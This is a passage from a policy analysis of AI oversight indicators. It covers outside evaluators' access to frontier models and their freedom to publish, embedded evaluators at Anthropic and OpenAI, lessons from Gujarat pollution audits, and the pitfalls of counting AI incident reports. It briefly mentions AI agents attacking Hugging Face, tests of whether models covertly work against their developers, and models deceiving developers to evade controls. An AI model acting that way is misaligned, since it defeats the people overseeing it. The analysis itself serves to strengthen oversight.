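The compiler also has to decide whose access counts. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, separates access by governments, by independent evaluators, and by cybersecurity specialists who use a model to defend other systems. The indicator should leave out the cybersecurity specialists because they are not examining the model, although giving a bank's security team early access to a powerful model, for example, may be sensible. It should include government examiners, preferably on a separate line, because they may have legal powers that a nonprofit lacks and may also have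 reasons to keep results secret.

### Applying the indicator to 2026

For ordinary releases, Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators have mostly tested model checkpoints (saved versions of a model) through an interface, citing Anthropic and OpenAI for tests of pre-release checkpoints. Outside evaluators may therefore have tested a high share of those two companies' 2026 models at interface depth. It is much less clear whether they could publish freely. Anthropic's own classification of evaluators lists SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests for biological risks, as needing the company's permission to publish. A review that requires such permission scores zero on the indicator, regardless of its quality.

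The deeper examinations on record for 2026 are difficult to match to releases.

| What outsiders examined | Deepest access | Before a release? | Free to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute) | Not confirmed | Probably | Not confirmed, since the results are joint |
| Top internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR) | Raw reasoning, and answers from the companies | Not confirmed which models the companies later released | Yes, with some unmarked omissions |
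| Anthropic's agent monitoring (METR) | Live systems | Not tied to a release | Yes, as part of METR's wider report |
| OpenAI's agent monitoring (METR and Redwood) | Internal code, documents and some staff | Not tied to a release | Summary only |
| Anthropic's February risk report (METR) | Non-public evidence | Not tied to a release | Yes |

None of the five clearly meets every condition. The Astra results come closest on timing, but a joint publication does not show whether the British institute could have published alone. On this evidence, the lower bound for frontier releases in 2026 is zero. A firm upper bound would require the terms of every evaluation mentioned in a system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model. Developers could resolve most of this uncertainty by stating briefly in each card who tested the model, for how long, with what access, and who had the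 final say on publication.

Some of these examinations were still valuable. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four competing companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Charnock and colleagues add that METR could publish without the companies' approval. METR states that, except where noted, it omitted nothing important to its conclusions, but readers can't see where each omission was made.

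METR has also used its freedom to disagree, concluding in a review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the report did not adequately support its claim about the risks of AI systems speeding up AI research (METR, 2026). Among other things, METR objected that a survey of how people used the model had a sample too small and questions too coarse to show much about overall risk. Publishing this criticism is better evidence of independence than any contract clause. The review also had limits. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that Anthropic's report relies substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate.

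### Embedded evaluators and the promises of September 2026

An embedded assessment gives outsiders access to a developer's systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees doing comparable work, usually in the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues want every frontier developer to host one, covering at least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. They recommend a continuous presence because monitoring and permissions change too quickly for the findings of a yearly visit to stay accurate. They compare this to US nuclear power, where the regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant.

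The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep editorial control. A named senior employee would have to answer for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board. Escalation to a government body would come later, and Charnock and colleagues concede it may be hard to arrange while participation is voluntary.

Their proposal shows that an indicator based on releases misses models that a company uses only internally. A second indicator could measure the share of frontier developers that host a continuous assessment on terms that pass the same publication test.

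In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with ongoing access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outsiders employee-like access too. Later that month both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a voluntary accord at the White House. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, quotes the accord as encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could probably satisfy that wording by hiring a consultancy for a week. How evaluators should be funded, how much access they should have and whom they should report to all remained undecided.

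Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator shows why the definition of independence matters. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture, whose specialist AI business Faculty would lead the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

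The arrangement with METR that followed in October is much stronger. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication and can ask METR to remove information only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR was then the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier scheme, which leaves Accenture's position unclear.

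OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November, with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Evaluator | Main task | Length | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
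| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Not stated | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

He welcomes the work and the choice of evaluators, but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. The engagements are short pilots, the evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. Apollo's terms are still fairly good on the publication test. OpenAI may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, and if OpenAI declines to attest to something an employee said, Apollo can tell readers that it declined.

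He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes such a check, because outsiders often can't tell whether a company adheres to the framework it has published. The paper treats compliance separately from the framework's quality, so a company with lax rules could pass easily. Compliance reviews still usefully complement model testing, because a model may do well in every test even though its developer skipped half the promised steps, and those steps might have caught the next model's faults.

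### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether payment and selection affect auditors comes from industrial pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor.

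The system's formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their licence. But plants that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

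The sample was all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
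3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings during unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the probability of these back-checks but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

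Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This allowed a direct comparison between the auditors' reports and the colleges' measurements.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
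| Excess of auditors' readings over back-checks in the share within the limit, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, much as the ambulance times clustered just under eight minutes. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

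Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new one. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the change.

Plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, a survey of all the plants the researchers could reach found pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. Most of the reduction came from the plants with the highest emissions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties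 for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they could not measure how much each contributed. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, although the researchers did not randomise its introduction.

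### What carries over to AI evaluators

The most relevant result for AI is that audit firms working under both systems reported differently when their clients could no longer choose or pay them, so a good reputation is not enough to guarantee honest reports. METR's criticism of Anthropic suggests that some AI evaluators start from a much better position than Gujarat's auditors did. But METR needs access from developers as much as the auditors needed fees, and a developer that never pays an evaluator can still punish it by offering less access next time.

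Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A public body could collect a fee from every frontier developer and pay evaluators at fixed rates. This would also address the funding shortage that the White House accord left unresolved.

Random assignment is harder because few organisations can do this work, and they specialise. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and SecureBio studies biological risks, so a lottery among all evaluators would often pick one without the right expertise. A lottery among those qualified for a particular task might be feasible where there are at least three or four. Otherwise the public body could choose the evaluator itself, which would at least prevent the developer from choosing.

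In a back-check, a second team would repeat a random part of the first team's tests on the same version of the model. The engineering colleges could use standard equipment on standard pollutants, but two honest AI teams may well get different results because one is better at drawing out what a model can do, so a single discrepancy would prove little. There would also be far fewer reports to check. If a public body re-examined 20% of them at random and an evaluator softened three reports in a year, there would be about a 51% chance that none of the three would be checked (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Checking half of all reports would cut that chance to about 13%, and would be affordable with perhaps a few dozen reports a year.

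The fall in emissions is the result least likely to carry over to AI. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants in the year before the study, so an honest report could have serious consequences for a plant. An AI evaluator working under a voluntary agreement can embarrass a developer and perhaps alarm its customers. Without a regulator that acts on the findings, more truthful reports might not make models much safer.

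### How a developer could improve the record without opening up

The most obvious method is to choose a friendly examiner. An evaluator that hopes for another contract may be lenient without being asked. Companies can also reward individual evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job with the developer or its competitors, and American law already imposes a one-year wait on certain senior bank examiners. They also suggest rotating evaluators, though new evaluators would lack the familiarity with a company's systems that makes embedded work useful.

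A developer can also influence what its staff tell evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, colleagues who read about the case may be more careful about what they tell evaluators, and a count of interviews would not show this.

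Outsiders will find it difficult to criticise a short test window, because every examination has to end. METR and Redwood planned two days on site to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, but needed six. If OpenAI had refused the extension, the investigation would still have been recorded as complete. Announcing the dates in advance also gives a company time to tidy its documents. Unannounced visits would help, as they did in Gujarat, but a developer may need notice to arrange vetting and secure equipment. A permanent team on site would mostly avoid the problem.

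An outside assessment with a narrow scope can be accurate and reassuring but cover something unimportant. For example, a developer that expects problems with its monitoring can instead invite outsiders to test how well its model refuses dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says developers can use outside assessments "in appropriate contexts" to complement the work of their internal teams. This is a reasonable description of current practice, but as a rule it would let the company decide which questions outsiders may ask. Evaluators could address this by publishing the scope they requested alongside the scope they were given. OpenAI partly did this itself in November, when it acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey.

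In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is probably right that even a team this large can't cover everything. They can still find serious faults, since one person found several in three weeks, but what they don't mention shouldn't count as approved.

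Selective publication can distort the record most. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learns that an assessment took place. They think it might persuade reluctant companies to take part. Suppose outsiders complete ten assessments, four of them unfavourable, and developers block three of the four. Only 14% of the published reports (one in seven) would then be unfavourable, when the true rate is 40%. The indicator partly guards against this, because an assessment under an exit clause scores zero even if the developer never uses the clause. Evaluators could also register every engagement before it starts, as medical researchers register trials, so that a missing report would be visible.

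### Security and confidentiality

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for RUSI, examines the risks of giving outside evaluators access. An attacker who stole an evaluator's credentials might copy a model, tamper with it or remove its safeguards. According to ThreatCluster (2026), the report's Access-Risk Matrix maps types of access against such threats. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* adds that access varies enormously between countries and companies, and that there is no agreed vocabulary for describing it. This affects the indicator because two developers may both claim "deep access" but mean different things.

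One of the main recommendations in RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* is that security concerns should not impede evaluations that are critical to safety. It also reports that Google sponsored the project, which might have been expected to make it favour caution. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) similarly looks for ways to make deeper access secure, and compares testing through an interface to "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe". Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims that a model will stay under control. Apollo would benefit from wider access, but the flaws that METR found at Anthropic support its argument.

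On-site access addresses much of the security objection. In the July pilot at OpenAI, staff accompanied the two evaluators, who used company devices that never left the premises. This arrangement would be harder for an attacker to exploit than a password sent over the internet. Deeper access on site can therefore be safer than shallow remote access, and a developer that cites security should explain why it doesn't offer on-site access.

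Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an evaluator can't forget what they've learned. Someone who sits near engineers for months will overhear things, and might later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can separate evaluators from unrelated work, screen their notes and require them to wait before joining a rival. They point out that an ordinary employee may be free to move to a competitor directly, so an evaluator bound by a well-drafted agreement could be less of a risk.

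Of the objections to outside access, legal exposure has the weakest answer. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an evaluator's findings could end up in court in the same way. The evaluator can warn the developer of a demand and ask for confidential treatment, but neither step guarantees secrecy. While assessments are voluntary, a company that invites scrutiny takes on a legal risk that its less open competitors avoid. Charnock and colleagues say that developers will largely have to accept this risk. Requiring assessments of every frontier developer would at least remove the advantage of staying closed.

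## What the number of incident reports shows

Incident reports record harm that has already happened, unlike the faults that outside examiners look for before anyone gets hurt. This makes the reports the closest of the four indicators to what AI policy is supposed to change, but their number depends on how often people notice and report harm as well as how often it happens.

### The reporting equation

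The expected number of reports in a year is the product of four factors:

*N* = *E* × *h* × *d* × *r*

Here *E* is exposure, the number of occasions on which an AI system could have caused harm, and *h* is the rate of harmful events per occasion. Their product is the number of harmful events. The probability that someone detects an event is *d*, and the probability that someone then reports it is *r*.

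Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harmful events in a year. People detect 20% of them and report half of those, so 10% of the events are reported, or 100. The next year, better safeguards cut the number of events to 500, while better monitoring and a new reporting service raise detection to 50% and reporting to 80%. Now 40% of the events are reported, or 200, so reports have doubled even though the number of harmful events has halved. Reports can also fall while harmful events increase. If events had instead doubled to 2,000 and only 2% were reported, the count would have fallen from 100 to 40.

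*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from harm to database into six steps. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise AI as the cause, a record has to survive, the record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If 70% of events pass each step, about 12% reach the database. Raising the rate to 80% at every step brings that to about 26%, which more than doubles the count.

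### Public databases and official channels

Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors check them. The database covers "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part, so its total includes near misses. The other large public source, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, is mostly automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service first groups articles about the same event. Language models then classify each AI-related event as an incident if it caused harm, a hazard if it plausibly could have, or neither.

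When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two databases, the AIID held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Part of the gap comes from how the databases group articles. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and articles that appear later are likely to become a separate event. A lawsuit filed a year after an accident could count as a second incident. The monitor also picks up general articles about a kind of harm, while the AIID's editors sometimes put several related events under one title.

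Official channels define incidents more narrowly, and most of the reports they receive stay confidential. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several of the legal definitions.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No duty to publish |
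| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours, according to the governor's announcement | Yearly reports by a new state office, after the law takes effect in 2027 |

The EU has a second channel for the largest general-purpose models, whose providers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Reports from the two channels go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, expected the EU's reporting mandate to take effect in August 2026. But in July an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to December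 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This probably delays most of the reports too.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the values that training produced) and losing control of a model, count only if they cause death or injury. A thief could therefore copy a frontier model's weights without causing a reportable incident, provided nobody was hurt. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Only the fourth can cover a near miss. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

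Mengesha and colleagues say the two state laws do not require public disclosure. This is true of individual reports, but SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to send the governor and legislature an anonymised summary every year from January 2027. None of the official channels appears to have released a count by December 2026. Even a published count of zero would be hard to interpret, because so few events qualify.

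### From 233 incidents to 362

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that the AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. These figures accurately reflect the database, though a footnote explains that its editors keep revising earlier years as well. The next table shows some ways the count could have grown by this much.

| Exposure | Harm per use | Chance that an event enters the database | Total harm |
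|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.55 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Up 55% |
| Unchanged | × 1.55 | Unchanged | Up 55% |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | × 1.55 | Unchanged |
| × 3 | × 0.26 | × 2 | Down 22% |
| × 3 | Unchanged | × 0.52 | Up 200% |

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) presents the same figures under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm" and takes the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than they can assure its safety. It also calls the counts severe underestimates, which is almost certainly right. Undercounting distorts the trend only if the share of incidents missing from the counts changes over time, and there are good reasons to think it does.

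Media attention probably affects the AIID most. Its contributors mainly submit articles they come across, so more coverage of AI means more submissions even if AI causes no more harm. The pool of contributors is also small, with 123 named people sending in 84% of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted. Editors can also raise the total by searching harder. For February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) describes 109 new entries, including older incidents that an editor found through targeted searches of news from the Balkans and southeastern Europe.

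News coverage of AI incidents can also lead to more coverage, because it makes journalists and readers more likely to notice the next case. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts how an AIID blog post called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* ran a headline about fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a "study".

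Coverage may also decline as AI becomes ordinary. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, suggests that growing underreporting outweighs the effect of greater attention, because routine failures no longer make the news. The OECD says on its monitor's website that incidents are getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share could mean that AI has become safer relative to its use, or only that newspapers now print more articles about AI companies' finances.

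The news also misses some kinds of harm more than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that data drawn from the media overrepresents large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event to report.

Stanford HAI also has evidence from a survey of organisations rather than from the news. The share of organisations that reported any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those with incidents, the share reporting three to five rose from 30% to 50%, while the share reporting one or two fell from 42% to 29%. Stanford HAI interprets this as an increase in incidents. That is plausible, but the share that had more than five incidents or gave some other answer fell from 28% to 21%, so the average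 could have risen or fallen.

The number of incident reports can differ greatly from the underlying rate, as an example from Mengesha and colleagues shows. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users raised the subject.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 10 |
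| The same, without duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Both databases show a steep rise in incident reports. Estimates by Mengesha and colleagues suggest that total harm rose by much less and that harm per conversation fell, which could not be inferred from the jump from 2 entries to 12. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. The shares of bad responses also come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, so the true shares were probably lower in both years. Mengesha and colleagues' model gives a probability of only 59% that harm per conversation fell while exposure rose.

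### What to divide by

Santoro calls the missing measure of exposure the "denominator problem". The table lists possible denominators for the settings he discusses and for two more, chatbots and a developer's internal agents.

| Setting | Possible denominator | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Miles driven | Companies, which report them to California |
| Chatbots | Conversations or users | Developers, who publish some figures when they choose to |
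| Hiring | Decisions that AI influenced | Employers and software vendors, who don't have to report them |
| Hospitals | Model outputs, AI-assisted decisions, or patient encounters | Hospitals, though most health records don't mark which decisions involved AI |
| Deepfakes | Files generated or people exposed | Nobody |
| AI agents inside a developer | Hours of work or actions taken | The developer |

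The choice of denominator can change the conclusion. Suppose a hospital records 20 harms in 10,000 patient encounters involving AI, during which its systems produce 1 million outputs. The rate is 2 harms per 1,000 encounters, or 0.02 per 1,000 outputs. If a software update doubles the outputs per patient, the rate per output halves, but patients are no safer. A company free to choose its denominator would presumably pick the one that grows fastest. Santoro's middle option, counting the decisions clinicians make in response to AI recommendations, therefore seems best for hospitals. They could count these decisions with better record-keeping, and the count would include only moments when AI could have affected care. As he points out, establishing whether AI caused the harm would still require a comparison with patients treated without it.

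Self-driving cars are the best test of media-based counts, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the state's monthly collisions with the AIID's vehicle incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID recorded at most 4 incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation was only 0.12, and allowing for late news coverage raised it to no more than 0.20. Part of the mismatch may be due to scope, since the AIID series appears to include Tesla cars with a human supervisor and a few crashes outside California. Even so, the result suggests that news reports are a poor way to track month-to-month changes in harm.

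Abraham and colleagues also divided the number of AIID incidents by miles driven. The count was flat and the rate per million miles fell, which they take as a sign that more driving explains the number of incidents, not greater danger. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are also consistent with no change in the rate.

For deliberate misuse, a good denominator may be impossible to get, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and their failures go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams, and concluded that the evidence could not support a trend in either case.

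### Hospitals that report more

Hospitals have collected incident reports for much longer than AI companies, and researchers have compared the numbers with other evidence about safety. In 1996 the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson published a study of medication errors in eight hospital units. She had expected units with better leadership and teamwork to have fewer errors, but their detected error rates were higher. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to admit mistakes.

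Later research in England had similar findings. Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) found that acute hospitals with higher rates of reporting to a national system had better results on safety culture in a staff survey and better ratings for risk management. They found no apparent association between reporting rates and mortality. Howell and colleagues (2015) examined nearly 5.9 million reports sent to the same system over a decade and also found no significant association with mortality. Hospitals facing more legal claims per bed tended to report fewer incidents.

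These correlations don't prove that more reporting makes patients safer, and hospital mortality is a crude measure of safety because most patients who die in hospital die of their illness. But the correlations are strong evidence against treating the hospitals that report the fewest incidents as the safest, and the same reasoning applies to AI developers. If a hospital or developer reports unusually few incidents, that is more reason to inspect it than to praise it.

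The number of unreported harms can also be very large. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' incident systems with a review of patients' records and estimated that the systems had captured about 14% of the events that harmed patients. In most of the missed cases, staff had not thought of the event as something they should report. A chatbot's developer could well capture a smaller share of harms because, unlike nurses and doctors at the bedside, it usually isn't present when someone follows the chatbot's advice.

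### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for it, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report. NASA's analysts may call back with questions, then remove identifying details and put the report in a public database. They can also send an alert about an urgent hazard.

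Reporters get two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the reports as evidence for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. And if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will not penalize someone who filed a report within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the person has had no other violation in the previous five years. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year, and NASA warns readers not to use the numbers to estimate how often incidents happen, because reporting is voluntary.

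No widely adopted system collects reports of near misses in AI, according to Sidhu and colleagues. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers report incidents and near misses to government and to each other. Only developers that contribute would receive the others' safety information. This gives companies a reason to take part, though a company that thinks it is ahead might expect to share more than it receives.

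The protections for pilots would be harder to copy. NASA can hide a pilot among hundreds of thousands of others, but there are only a few frontier developers, so a strange enough incident would identify the company even if the report didn't name it. Immunity also works in aviation because the FAA can punish pilots. An AI company that faces no penalty gains little from immunity. Individual employees have more to fear, so the most useful part to copy might be a neutral body that accepts their reports in confidence.

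### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

If two databases collect incidents independently, the overlap between them reveals roughly how many both have missed. Ecologists use the method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. Suppose one database has 120 incidents, a second has 80, and 24 appear in both. The first database then contains 24 of the second's 80, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 120 / 0.3 = 400. The general formula, known as the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, is:

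Total = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m* = (120 × 80) / 24 = 400

The two databases contain 176 different incidents (120 + 80 − 24), so the estimate implies that 224 are missing from both. Because only 24 incidents appear in both databases, the 95% range for the total is about 280 to 500, accounting for chance alone.

The larger error comes from assuming that the databases are independent. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AIID and the OECD monitor draw on largely overlapping sources. Suppose 2,000 incidents happened but only 400 reached the news. If the first database picks up 30% of those 400 and the second picks up 20%, they will have 120 and 80 incidents and share 24. The formula returns 400, the number of incidents in the news. It would return the same answer if 10,000 incidents had happened, because an incident that never reaches the news can't appear in either database. Differences in severity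 also lower the estimate, because both databases are likely to include a fatal crash and miss a minor one, which raises the overlap.

Other errors raise the estimate. If the person comparing the lists fails to recognise 6 of the 24 shared incidents because the titles differ, the overlap falls to 18 and the estimate rises to 533. Duplicate entries in one list also inflate it. And if an AIID editor looks for incidents that other databases have missed, the overlap will be smaller than it would be by chance.

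*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which describes a large set of aviation accident records, dropped a plan to use this method because the two outside lists meant to provide the check had already been added to the set. Comparing them would have measured "a subset of the corpus against itself". The same problem rules out some pairs of AI databases. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that adds severity ratings to incidents from existing databases, so the tracker can't serve as a second list, although its ratings are useful.

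A better second list would come from outside the news, such as from insurance claims, hospital records or the confidential reports that developers file under SB 53. California's Office of Emergency Services could match those reports against the AIID and publish only the three numbers in the formula. Few incidents will meet the law's definition, though, so the overlap may take years to become large enough to be useful.

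### How the count could be gamed

Companies can argue for narrow definitions while legislators are still writing the law. An early version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to harms on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version uses California's definition, which is broader but still excludes most near misses. A developer can also interpret a vague term in its own favour. Under SB 53, the developer is the first to decide whether a model's deception "materially" increased catastrophic risk.

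Merging events is even easier. If one fault causes a system to give dangerous medical advice to 300 people, a company can call it one incident, while a campaign group could call it 300. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases among the unsettled questions, and entries in the AIID already range from a single case to tens of thousands. Publishing both the number of distinct faults and the number of people affected would make merging pointless, since it lowers only the first number.

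A company can fail to report incidents without breaking the law, because SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident. A company that monitors its models badly therefore has less to report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the misuse figures OpenAI and Anthropic publish partly reflect how much each company spends on detection. A company that spends more finds more misuse, so a target for fewer incidents would penalise it.

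A developer can instead flood the regulator with trivial reports. If an agency receives 1,000 reports a year, has time to investigate 200, and can't tell the 5 serious ones from the rest, there is about a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power) that it will investigate none of the five. Submitting so many reports also makes the developer look open. Requiring developers to rate the severity of each report, and penalizing ratings that turn out to be much too low, would help.

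### Better measures than the total

The easiest improvement is to measure time to report, because the official channels already have deadlines. It consists of two intervals, from the event to its discovery and from its discovery to the report. The first reflects how well the developer monitors its systems, and the second how willing it is to report what it finds. A developer that reports within a day of discovery may still have overlooked the problem for six months. The European Commission's template asks for the dates on which an incident started, ended and was discovered, but Sidhu and colleagues criticise it for not formally defining these dates. A company could shorten the second interval by claiming to have discovered the incident later than it did, so regulators would need to check internal records.

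Average reporting delays can mislead. An incident from November 2026 can appear in December's figures only if someone reported it within weeks, so delays for recent incidents look short. The average also depends on the mix of incidents. Abraham and colleagues found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving cars in the AIID, but a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021. Calculating the share of incidents reported within 15 days of discovery, once those 15 days have passed, avoids the first problem, and separate figures for each type of incident would avoid the second.

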